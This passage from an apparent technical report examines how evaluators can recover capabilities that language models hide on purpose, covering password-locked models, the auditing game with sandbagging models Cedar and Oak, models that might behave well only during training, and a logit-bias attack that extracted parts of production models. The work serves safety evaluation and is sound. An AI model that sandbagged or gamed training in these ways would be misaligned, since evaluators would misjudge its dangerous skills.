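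Jang and colleagues note that PPO also depends on the model trying varied approaches, because it can't learn from a better attempt that the model never makes. Under GRPO, the uninformative prompts may even hinder learning, because many versions penalize moving away from the reference model, and that penalty is all that remains when the advantages vanish.

Someone with a large budget may still be able to train a model with a success rate of only 0.001. With 16 attempts at each of 10,000 prompts, about 160 prompts would have at least one success, and if training on those raises the success rate on the rest, the next round will have more. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for pass/fail rewards, the largest possible update from the reward is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts at the same prompt. By that measure, a group with one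 success in 16 can provide about half as much signal as an evenly split group, so the main obstacle is getting the first successes.

Several methods use computation more efficiently but don't remove that obstacle. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling and discards groups whose attempts all get the same score until it has a full batch of the rest. At s = 0.001, that takes about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, for each one it keeps. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids some of this sampling by predicting, before the model attempts a prompt, whether it has an intermediate chance of success. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one attempt in an all-wrong group with a past correct answer to the same prompt, which requires the model to have solved that prompt at least once.

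A grader that gives partial credit can help more, and an API customer may be able to write one. If a grader gives a program one point for each of ten tests it passes, two failed programs can score 2 and 5, and the model can learn from the difference. Partial credit only helps if earning it leads towards the real skill. A model could instead learn to pass the three easiest tests and stop improving.

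### Counting the bits

Information theory offers a rough way to compare these signals. Learning that an event with probability p has happened provides −log₂(p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss provides one bit. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million, a demonstration of that answer provides about 20 bits. A pass/fail score on the model's own attempt can provide one bit at most, and it does so only when passing and failing are equally likely. At any other success rate s, the average is

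−s log₂(s) − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

The essay *bits per sample* compares SFT with reinforcement learning using the unfinished sentence "The sky is". In SFT, the model learns immediately that the next word is "blue". In reinforcement learning, it might try "halcyon", learn that this is wrong, and keep guessing from a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

The table assumes that each prompt has one correct answer and that the model makes 16 attempts.

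| Probability of the correct answer | Chance of at least one success | Bits from a demonstration | Average bits from one pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 20 | 0.00002 |

If a model succeeds at a task with probability 0.001, almost 900 scored attempts provide as much information as one demonstration. The label on a preference pair, like the score on an attempt, carries at most one bit, although the two texts may teach the model more if it didn't write them.

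These figures are upper limits, and many of the bits in a demonstration are about its wording rather than the skill. Shorter demonstrations also tend to provide fewer bits, and a one-letter answer to a four-option question provides only two if the model was guessing evenly. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference may explain why their locked models needed many more demonstrations for multiple-choice questions than for tasks with long answers.

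Counting bits also makes reinforcement learning look worse than it is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls its continuing successes "pretty mysterious" on this reasoning, since one score may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens. Part of the explanation, at least for elicitation, is probably that a model with a hidden skill doesn't need to learn much. Picking one of 1,000 strategies it already has takes about 10 bits. If a tenth of its attempts succeed, 10,000 scored attempts provide up to 4,700 bits, more than enough. If only one in a million succeeds, they provide about 0.2 bits, and most likely none of the 10,000 succeeds. A shortage of information is therefore a serious problem mainly when the model almost never shows the skill.

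### Another model's probabilities

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The evaluator can do this with ordinary SFT on answers that the teacher wrote, or she can use the teacher's whole probability distribution at each step. If the teacher gives each possible next token v the probability q(v) and the student gives it p(v), the loss for that step is

loss = −[sum over all tokens v of q(v) × ln p(v)]

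Suppose a teacher answers the spider question with "eight" at 90%, "six" at 8% and "ten" at 2%. Training pushes each of the student's logits by the difference between the teacher's probability and the student's, so "eight" goes up by 0.64 and "six" goes down by 0.63. A single answer sampled from the teacher would contain only one of these words, and 8% of the time it would be "six".

Thinking Machines Lab observes that, over many samples, training on a teacher's answers and training on its logits aim at the same result. An API customer without the logits can therefore still distil the teacher into the student if she can buy enough answers, though somewhat less efficiently. Buying answers is not enough for another variant, on-policy distillation.

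In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher grades each token with the reward ln q − ln p, where p is the student's probability for that token and q is the teacher's. If the student writes "six" after giving it a probability of 71%, and the teacher gives it 8%, the reward is −2.2. The student learns where it went wrong even if every attempt in the group failed. In one example, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that began this approach but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before.

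On-policy distillation can take far less computation than SFT or reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 60% on AIME'24, a mathematics benchmark, after SFT on 400,000 examples. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimated that SFT would have needed about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score, but it extrapolated this instead of running the training. In the Qwen team's own comparison, its model reached 74.4% with distillation in 1,800 hours of processor time, and 67.6% with reinforcement learning in 17,920 hours.

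In these experiments, a small model learned mathematics from a capable teacher, but an evaluator of a leading model may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. She could try the same model with a worked solution in its prompt, or a version from before safety training if the developer provides it. In on-policy distillation, as in reinforcement learning, only what the student writes can be graded. Thinking Machines Lab recommends SFT first because it can make new tokens likely, while the on-policy method mostly chooses among tokens the student already uses. A grader-based service gives each answer a single score, so a customer can't enter a separate reward for each token.

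### What an evaluator can do with logits

Logits are useful even to an evaluator who has no teacher. Someone with the weights who calculates the probability of a known solution, as in the previous section, can also see which tokens make it unlikely. Suppose a correct solution has 200 tokens, and the model gives 199 of them a probability of 99% but the first only 0.01%. The whole solution has a probability of about 1 in 74,000, but given the first token, the model would complete it 13.5% of the time. A model that begins almost every reply with a refusal could produce this pattern. An evaluator could see from the logits that only the first token is the obstacle, but would probably see only failures when sampling.

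The same numbers help to forecast whether reinforcement learning can start. If the model makes 16 attempts per prompt from the beginning, about 2 groups of attempts in 10,000 would contain this solution. If someone with the weights supplied the first token each time, about 90% of groups would. Both forecasts are lower limits on success because the model may produce other correct solutions. An API customer has to estimate the success rate by sampling. If she sees no successes in n attempts, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show that it is below 0.001, she needs roughly 3,000 failed attempts on comparable prompts.

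Forecasts are harder for reasoning models, whose final answer depends on thousands of tokens of reasoning. Someone with the model's weights can sample, say, 100 chains of reasoning and calculate the probability of the correct answer after each. If the average is 0.5%, they have a usable estimate. A person who only counts correct answers would see none in about 60% of such sets of 100.

A model can have a skill and still assign correct answers a low probability. A password-locked model, for example, may assign them almost no probability without the password. Comparing the probabilities of different answers may be more informative. If a model consistently assigns correct programs a higher probability than nearly identical programs with a subtle bug, it probably has some of the relevant knowledge, even if it never writes either kind. Recognising good code is easier than writing it, so this result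 is a reason to investigate further rather than proof that the model can write correct programs.

Logits also show whether a model is losing variety during training. The usual measure is entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the possible next tokens. For the spider question it is about 1 bit. If training moved 99.8% of the probability to "six", it would fall to about 0.02 bits, and 16 attempts would nearly always be identical. Jang and colleagues describe the extreme case, where a model always writes the same answer, so all the rewards are equal and learning stops. An experimenter who notices falling entropy can add a reward for variety or raise the sampling temperature, a number that divides all the logits. At a temperature of 2, the chance of "eight" in the original example rises from 26% to 33%. A customer can look for repetition among sampled answers, but she will notice the loss later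 and measure it less precisely.

### Why providers restricted token probabilities

OpenAI's API once let customers see the probability the model assigned to text it had not written. They could submit a passage, use the "echo" setting to have the API repeat it, and request the log-probability of each token. An evaluator could have used this to measure how likely the model was to produce a given correct solution. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two options in 2023.

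Their own work led to a further restriction. A typical language model ends with a large matrix that turns h internal numbers into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, might be only 4,096, so every list of logits is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. Once an attacker has collected lists for enough prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of prompts needed to reach this point reveals the width, and the lists also reveal the final matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

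No production API that the researchers knew of returned full logits, but some returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias, a number the customer could add to a chosen token's logit. Suppose a customer wants to know how likely the model is to answer the spider question with "nine". She adds 10 to its logit, and the API now returns equal probabilities for "nine" and "six". Without the bias, the logit for "nine" must be 10 lower than the logit for "six", so "nine" is about 22,000 times less likely, which puts it at 0.003%. An attacker can recover the whole list by repeating this for four tokens at a time.

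Carlini and colleagues used this method to extract the entire final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that width at 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Their measurements levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650, and they attributed the excess over 4,096 to faulty outputs, so their figure is partly a guess. They also showed how to recover a full set of probabilities, after some preparation, with about 800 calls instead of 25,000.

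Carlini and colleagues notified the affected providers in December 2023. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited customers' use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer noticed that the bias still changed what the model wrote but no longer changed the probabilities that the API returned. The change made the attack more expensive and removed an evaluator's cheapest way to look up the probability of an unlikely token.

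Customers may still be able to score a solution, though more slowly, where an API accepts logit bias, which OpenAI continues to document. A customer can raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it instead of its usual first choice. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues needed about 10 queries per token for a simple version of this search and 3.7 for a better one. At those rates, scoring a 200-token solution would take about 740 to 2,000 queries, and the API would also have to let the customer start from each partial solution. Where an API returns the 20 most likely tokens, the customer can at least put an upper limit on the probability of any token missing from the list, since it can't be more likely than the twentieth.

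Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers had no need to change their APIs, because knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor rebuild it, and full probabilities help outsiders detect when a provider has quietly changed a model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer, but they worried that later attacks would extract more. APIs have continued to leak small details. For example, *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, showed that a single API call could reveal which number format a model used. The risk that competitors will imitate a model is a stronger reason for secrecy. That risk applies less to an evaluator who only wants the probabilities of a few hundred known solutions, because a provider could return one number per solution without revealing the rest of the distribution.

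## How much hidden skill does supervised fine-tuning recover?

Supervised fine-tuning is the training method most often available to API customers. In theory it suits hidden skills well, because it pushes the model hardest towards answers it almost never gives. In most experiments on locked models, it has recovered nearly all of the hidden skill when researchers had good demonstrations of the tested task. It has recovered much less, and sometimes nothing, when the demonstrations were poor or came from another task.

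### How many demonstrations it takes

In the original experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks, then fine-tuned them without the password. They trained for many epochs on one to several hundred demonstrations. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and the final test, so a model could not raise its score by memorising answers.

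| Task | Locked model | Source of demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek coding model | GPT-4 | Close to the password score; 4 demonstrations nearly as good as 512 |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek mathematics model | GPT-4 | Close to the password score; 4 nearly as good as 512 |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | DeepSeek coding model | GPT-4, which had inserted the mistake | 4 nearly as good as 512, but well below the password score |
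| MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions | Mistral 7B | The answer key | Close to the password score after a few hundred |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One program contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so most of that gain must come from a skill the model already had. MMLU took more demonstrations, probably because its one-letter answers carry little information and a model can easily memorise them without changing how it answers other questions.

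Correct examples in the prompt did not recover the hidden skill as fine-tuning did. The locked model had learned to answer badly even though every MMLU prompt included a correctly answered question.

The form of the lock made little difference. In one variation, the researchers replaced the password with a lock based on the language and format of the problem, so the model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions fixed this, although the model had seen none while the researchers were building the lock. This is encouraging because a real model's underperformance is unlikely to depend on a literal password.

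### Weak or ill-fitting demonstrations

GPT-4 was much stronger than the models it was demonstrating for, but an evaluator of a leading model may have nothing better than an older model's attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried demonstrations from Llama 7B, which made many more mistakes. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below the scores they reached with the password, and more demonstrations did not bring them up to those scores. SFT trains a model to copy its teacher's mistakes along with its successes. The locked models probably outperformed Llama 7B because they could not copy its mistakes exactly.

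Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of at least one real evaluation. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for skills relevant to hacking and to weapons of mass destruction by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was bad at these tasks, the training may have taught Claude 3 to be bad at them too.

When a model's score stops rising with more demonstrations, the model may have reached its limit, or it may have learned to imitate a weak teacher. Suppose a model scores 40% after 64 demonstrations and still scores 40% after 512. The evaluator can grade the demonstrations themselves, and if they score close to 40%, say 38%, she should suspect that the teacher's skill is limiting the model's score.

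Correct demonstrations can also fail to recover a skill if the model can't imitate them well. This probably explains the poor result on explaining mistakes in programs. The password score on that task came from a model that the researchers had improved with repeated rounds of preference tuning, and SFT on GPT-4's explanations never reached that score. Training on the improved model's explanations instead brought the result very close to it. An outside evaluator would not have those explanations, because getting them requires a version of the model that already performs at its best.

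### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could use these methods when they didn't know which models were hiding something. In their auditing game, published in December 2025, a red team prepared two models that sandbagged (Cedar and Oak) and three that were harmless (Baobab, Maple and Yew). A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they were underperforming. The red team was allowed to mislead the blue team by giving its models strange but harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-answer.

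The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each harmless model, and support every accusation with understandable evidence. It could compare the models with a small Llama model it knew was harmless.

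In the first of the game's two phases, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could train on up to 16 demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1. This limit was meant to represent an evaluator who can write only a few demonstrations by hand.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
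|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that it would be confident deploying only Cedar.

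Training completely changed the team's view of Cedar. For each test, the team trained Cedar for many epochs on one transcript of Claude solving a problem that Cedar had struggled with. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been hiding the most skill. After training on a demonstration from the same test, Cedar always did better than it did with its password.

Oak was underperforming only on the hacking exercises. The blue team trained it on reasoning and programming, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on a hacking demonstration. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one successful hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. They believe this result would have convinced the blue team that Oak was underperforming, although everyone knew that by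 then.

The final score of two out of five therefore understates how well training worked. A single demonstration of the right task fully elicited both sandbaggers. The blue team lost Oak because it didn't run that training in time, and lost Baobab partly because harmless models also improved.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

To remove sandbagging, an evaluator only has to make sure that no model is still underperforming when she tests it. It doesn't matter if an honest model improves too. Detecting sandbagging is harder, because she has to decide whether a model that improved had been sandbagging.

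Harmless models improved quite a lot. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions after one demonstration, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles. Ten points was also the minimum gap for a sandbagger, so a gain of this size could come from a sandbagger or an honest model that had only learned what a good answer looks like.

The improvements on tic-tac-toe were larger still, with most models reaching nearly 100%. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking that their demonstrations don't contain the answers to the test.

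The size of a gain also does not measure how much the model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, so a gain of 35 gives a recovery fraction of about 2.7. The extra 22 points probably came from correcting ordinary under-elicitation. For instance, the demonstration may have shown Oak how to use the tools properly. A password score is the best the experimenters got by unlocking the model, which may be able to do better.

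Some of the measured gains may also be luck, because the blue team trained for many epochs and kept the version that improved most on the test. Even if training had no effect, the best of ten versions would score nearly 8 points above its true accuracy on average. This assumes independent errors and a standard error of 5 points, as on a 100-problem test. The real inflation is smaller because all the versions answer the same questions. An evaluator can avoid the inflation by choosing the version on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

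Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on removing sandbagging by training the model on the tested task. This is usually enough to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, since that decision depends more on the model's ability than on why it scored low at first. Detecting sandbagging is still important because a model that has been hiding its skills on purpose is a much bigger problem for the developer than one inaccurate test score.

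### Training on a different task

An evaluator who can't train the model on the dangerous task itself has to hope that training it on something else also unlocks the skill she cares about.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one type of problem and found that this often recovered hidden skill on other types. Training on one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, unlocked the rest almost perfectly. Training on one group of MMLU subjects usually unlocked the others, though the results varied by subject. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on either one raised performance on the other.

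This worked even when each subject had its own password, though these locks were weaker to begin with, especially where the model could not easily distinguish the subjects. One possible explanation is that telling good answers from bad ones in general may be simpler for the model than doing so only for a particular subject, such as biology.

Cedar behaved the same way. Training on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. This transfer didn't prove that a model was sandbagging, since the trusted Llama model showed it too. Llama gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles after training on one programming demonstration, the same as it gained from training on the puzzles directly.

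Oak showed almost no transfer. Training on reasoning puzzles raised its puzzle score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. The difference fits Redwood Research's condition that a model must also underperform on the training tasks. Greenblatt's models and Cedar underperformed on whatever the researchers trained them on, so training could correct a general habit of answering badly, whereas Oak was already trying on the reasoning puzzles and had no such habit to correct.

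The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to give helpful answers to harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, and most got worse. Teaching a model to comply doesn't help if it already complies but gives a bad answer. Taylor and colleagues note that this method had worked on locked models in earlier studies, which often used training data much closer to the tests.

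If a provider's screening rejects an API customer's hacking demonstrations, she can't rely on training on harmless tasks instead, because that failed on the one model in the game that underperformed selectively. Anti-refusal training is probably unavailable too, because a safety screen should reject a file full of helpful answers to harmful requests.

### Larger models

The 2024 experiments used small models that are now old. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) compared SFT with its authors' own method, which changes activations, on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The paper reports that this method closed 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions and matched fine-tuning on every model. This implies that SFT also recovered nearly all the hidden skill, at least on this kind of lock.

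*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports more uneven results. The team prompted four models to underperform, then trained each on four demonstrations. The table gives the models' average MMLU scores over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Model | Before training | After SFT on four demonstrations | With five correct examples in the prompt instead |
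|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 24% | 68% ± 9 | 16% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 27% | 64% ± 19 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 47% | 62% ± 7 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion (adapter only) | 17% | 74% ± 12 | 20% |

SFT helped all four models a great deal on average, but a single run could be badly misleading. Qwen3's scores had a standard deviation of 19 points across runs, so one run could easily have ended near 45% and another near 80%. Sixteen demonstrations raised Qwen3's average to 74% and cut the standard deviation to 2 points. An API customer with only a few demonstrations should repeat the training several times before concluding that it has failed.

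In the same experiments, on the three models where Niyigaba and colleagues tried both methods, training a small adapter gave MMLU scores 2 to 7 points lower than training the whole model. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they give little reason to think that a provider's use of small adapters seriously limits elicitation.

SFT did much worse on two password-locked Mistral models that Niyigaba and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark. It reached average scores of only 18% to 39%, whereas five correct examples in the prompt gave 51% and 58%. If they again used only a few demonstrations, the result fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions need a few hundred demonstrations. But evaluators who can fine-tune a model should still try prompting, because the two methods failed on different models and trying both takes little effort.

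### Reasoning models

Demonstrations are harder to use when a model reasons at length before it answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models often develop their own style of reasoning, and that training on another model's demonstrations may disrupt it.

In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, researchers prompted gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems but to try normally on everything else. They then trained it on programming answers from another model, gpt-4.1-nano, without any reasoning to imitate.

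In one version, the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on its own reasoning for each problem, followed by the other model's answer. This made it worse at mathematics even when they no longer told it to underperform. The reasoning often contradicted the answer, so the training in effect taught the model to ignore its own plans. In one case, gpt-oss-20b planned to build a table of prime factors, but the attached program did something else. Performance held up when the researchers removed the contradictory examples and fell further when they made the model reason at greater length.

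Another version left the reasoning blank during training. This avoided the damage and recovered a substantial part of the hidden performance. The recovery happened because training had made the model worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to underperform. The model also became less likely to obey harmless requests, such as saying the word "cat" three times. Becoming less obedient would not make a model start trying if it was sandbagging for its own reasons rather than because it was told to.

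Niyigaba and colleagues' results on prompted models warrant caution, because SFT may have weakened the instruction to underperform rather than anything more deeply rooted. In the experiments on gpt-oss-20b, training on ordinary programming demonstrations no longer recovered the hidden skill when the instruction to underperform appeared only in the final test.

Customers of Google's fine-tuning service could run into either problem, because they can supply an answer but not the reasoning that precedes it. If the service includes the model's own reasoning in training, a customer's demonstrations may contradict it. If the service leaves the reasoning out, the model practises answering without reasoning, and what it learns may not carry over to tests in which it does reason. Someone with the weights could read the reasoning and remove the contradictory examples, as these researchers did.

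### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

Some tasks have no good demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues give the example of open-ended research, where even experts may be unable to write a good one. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden skill may exceed that of the people demonstrating the task. If a model can find software flaws that human experts miss, the experts' demonstrations are like those from Llama 7B, and training on them could make the model look only about as good as the experts.

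If evaluators can still recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, and SFT on mediocre demonstrations beforehand can help. If they can't judge the answers either, they have to train on tasks they can judge and hope the effect carries over to the tasks they can't, which did not happen with Oak.

### Would real sandbagging be harder to remove?

Greenblatt and colleagues worried that their locks were easy to undo because they had added them to finished models with a small amount of extra training. They checked this by training very small models, with 18 million parameters, on a toy task of applying a chain of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task before receiving the lock, while others learned both together from the beginning. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score. A lock added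 afterwards was also harder to remove when the researchers used more data to create it. Even so, all the models eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations.

Another of their results suggests that some password locks are fragile. On two of the four main tasks, training a locked model on a few of the weak model's bad answers slightly raised its score. The model couldn't have learned good work from those answers, so the training must have disturbed the lock. The effect was far too small to explain the gains from good demonstrations, but a deeply rooted tendency to sandbag would presumably be harder to weaken.

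Taylor and colleagues likewise caution that hidden skills may be harder to elicit from real sandbaggers than from Cedar and Oak. Both models came from the same Llama model, and the whole study had ten models, including those in a trial game, which was too few to estimate how often training would work. Neither study tested models whose developers had deliberately made them resistant to fine-tuning.

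Taylor and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a model performs well during training to avoid being changed, then goes back to underperforming. In SFT, such a model would recognise the training examples as training and already give the correct tokens a high probability. Tokens that are already likely produce only small updates, so SFT would barely change the model. An unusually low initial training loss, on a task where the model's own answers are bad, would be a reason to suspect this.

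## What can a custom reinforcement learning loop do that a grader-based service cannot?

In RFT, an API customer chooses the prompts and the grader, and the provider runs the rest of the training. Someone who has the model's weights can write a custom loop, a program that controls how the model attempts tasks, what environment it works in, how rewards are calculated and how they change the weights. This control matters most when a model rarely shows a skill.

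### One RFT job from start to finish

OpenAI illustrates its service with o4-mini answering questions about a fictional company's security. The model has to say whether company policy covers the question ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and briefly explain why. OpenAI's own service has probably lost this model, but Azure runs almost the same procedure:

1. The customer uploads a file of prompts, such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?", each with a reference verdict and explanation. A second file holds the validation prompts.
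2. She defines a grader. Here, half the score depends on whether the verdict matches the reference, and half on GPT-4o's rating of the explanation from 0 to 1.
3. The provider samples several answers to each prompt in a batch and runs the grader on every answer.
4. A policy-gradient update makes the high-scoring answers, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely.
5. At intervals, the provider scores the model on the validation prompts and saves a checkpoint.
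6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. If the tuned model passes the safety checks, she can then prompt it.

A correct verdict with an explanation rated 0.75 scores 0.875, and a wrong verdict with the same explanation scores 0.375. The customer can read the sampled answers and their grades from each validation round, which helps her notice a badly designed grader.

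In the training log that OpenAI published, one step took about 12 minutes, more than half of it spent updating the weights. The token totals imply about 500 attempts in that step. At that rate, the full 20-step job would take about four hours and include about 10,000 attempts. TensorZero's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* gives the price as $100 per hour of training, so a job of this size would cost roughly $400.

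### What a grader can score

OpenAI's *Graders* describes several types:

- A string check gives 1 if the answer equals or contains a reference text, and 0 otherwise.
- A text similarity grader gives a higher score the more closely the answer's wording resembles the reference.
- A model grader asks another model to read the answer and score it.
- A Python grader runs the customer's own program on the answer.
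- A multigrader combines other graders' scores with a formula.

One of OpenAI's examples asks the model for a person's name and email address. The multigrader scores the name by text similarity, because a small misspelling matters little, and the address by a string check, then averages the two scores. If the model writes "Jon Doe" instead of "John Doe", the name might score 0.93. The whole answer would then score about 0.97 if the address is right and about 0.47 if it is wrong.

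These graders cover many ordinary tasks, but dangerous skills are harder to grade. The Python grader runs for at most two minutes, with 2 GB of memory and no network access, and it can't call another model. It can test a short program but can't check whether an attack works against a practice network. Model graders must come from a fixed list, and the newest models on OpenAI's list date from April 2025. A customer training GPT-5 may therefore have a grader weaker than the model it judges, which violates Redwood Research's condition that judges must be able to recognise underperformance. Giving the grader a reference answer helps if someone can write one.

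A grader on the customer's own server would avoid most of these limits. It could use any model, a practice network or a human expert. Microsoft offers such "endpoint graders" on Azure, but only in a private preview. Amazon Bedrock's version is more open. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, customers can write a Lambda function, a program on Amazon's servers that receives the conversation and any reference material and returns a score. They can also use a model as the judge, and AWS supplies seven templates for common kinds of reward.

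### When the providers expect RFT to work

OpenAI tells customers to check several conditions before using reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). Qualified experts working independently should agree on the right answers, and one of the available graders has to suit the task. The model's average score should fall between the minimum and maximum possible, and a lucky guess shouldn't earn a high reward. The model must already succeed some of the time, because RFT can't improve it from a 0% success rate.

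*Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning* (Hang and Zhou, 2025), a talk by two members of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, suggests checking that the best score on a prompt improves as the model makes more attempts. Suppose a model solves 5% of prompts on the first attempt. If it solves 40% when given 16 attempts at each, RFT has plenty of successes to reinforce. If it still solves only 5%, it is probably solving the same easy prompts every time and never the others.

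A model that holds back on every attempt would fail this test even if it had the skill. A grader can only score the attempts the model makes, whereas a custom loop has more ways to change those attempts.

### Comparing the controls

OpenAI's *Methods* lists every RFT setting that a customer can change, and AWS's *RFTHyperParameters* does the same for Bedrock. AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* shows a longer configuration file for SageMaker, Amazon's platform for machine-learning engineers. The table compares these services with a custom loop, and the comparison is inferred from documentation rather than measured. A missing setting shows only that customers can't change it, since the provider may well adjust it internally.

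| Control in a custom loop | Does RFT offer it? | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts per prompt | Yes, within limits | More epochs |
| Sampling temperature | Only on SageMaker | More varied prompts |
| Exploration bonus (extra reward for trying something new) | No | A grader that remembers earlier answers |
| KL penalty (a charge for moving away from the starting model) | No | None |
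| Partial credit | Yes | Not needed |
| Rewards on reasoning | No | Grading an explanation in the answer |
| Many-turn tasks with live tools | By arrangement, or on some Amazon services | Splitting the task into single steps |
| Curriculum (easy tasks before hard ones) | No | A series of jobs |
| Demonstrations mixed into the run | No | A worked example in the prompt |
| Restarting from any checkpoint | Saved checkpoints only | Pausing to save more |

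### Getting more varied attempts

Bedrock allows 2 to 16 attempts per prompt. OpenAI and Azure instead offer a compute multiplier, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* explains that raising it produces more attempts per prompt. Microsoft allowed values from 0.5 to 3 but did not say how many attempts the default setting produces.

The limit on attempts per prompt probably matters less than it seems. An evaluator with 100 prompts, 16 attempts at each and 50 epochs gets 80,000 attempts, the same as a custom loop with 800 attempts per prompt and one epoch. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 80 of them will succeed even if it learns nothing during training. Cost is the greater obstacle, because at the speed of OpenAI's sample log, 80,000 attempts would take about 32 hours and cost $3,200.

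Raising the temperature can make rare attempts more common without extra sampling, but it works best when the experimenter can change it partway through an answer. Take the 200-token solution from earlier, where the first token had a probability of 0.01% and each of the others 99%. The model writes the whole solution about once in 74,000 attempts. If a custom loop raises the temperature to 2 for the first token only, that token's probability rises to about 1%, assuming it has one main competitor, and the solution appears about once in 750 attempts. If the temperature were raised for the whole answer, each later token's probability would fall to about 91%, and the solution would almost never appear. SageMaker's configuration file sets a single temperature for the whole answer, so even there a customer can't change it partway through.

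An exploration bonus rewards the model for trying a new approach. For coding problems, the experimenter might add 0.1 to the reward when a program uses a different algorithm from the other 15 attempts. This could help a model that has settled into one mediocre approach. OpenAI's Python grader sees one answer at a time and has no network access, so it can't compare an answer with earlier ones. A grader on the customer's own server could record earlier answers for comparison. Customers can also write variety into the prompts, such as by asking for a different algorithm in each copy of a problem. Neither substitute can reward the model for spreading its token probabilities more evenly, because calculating that bonus requires the probabilities.

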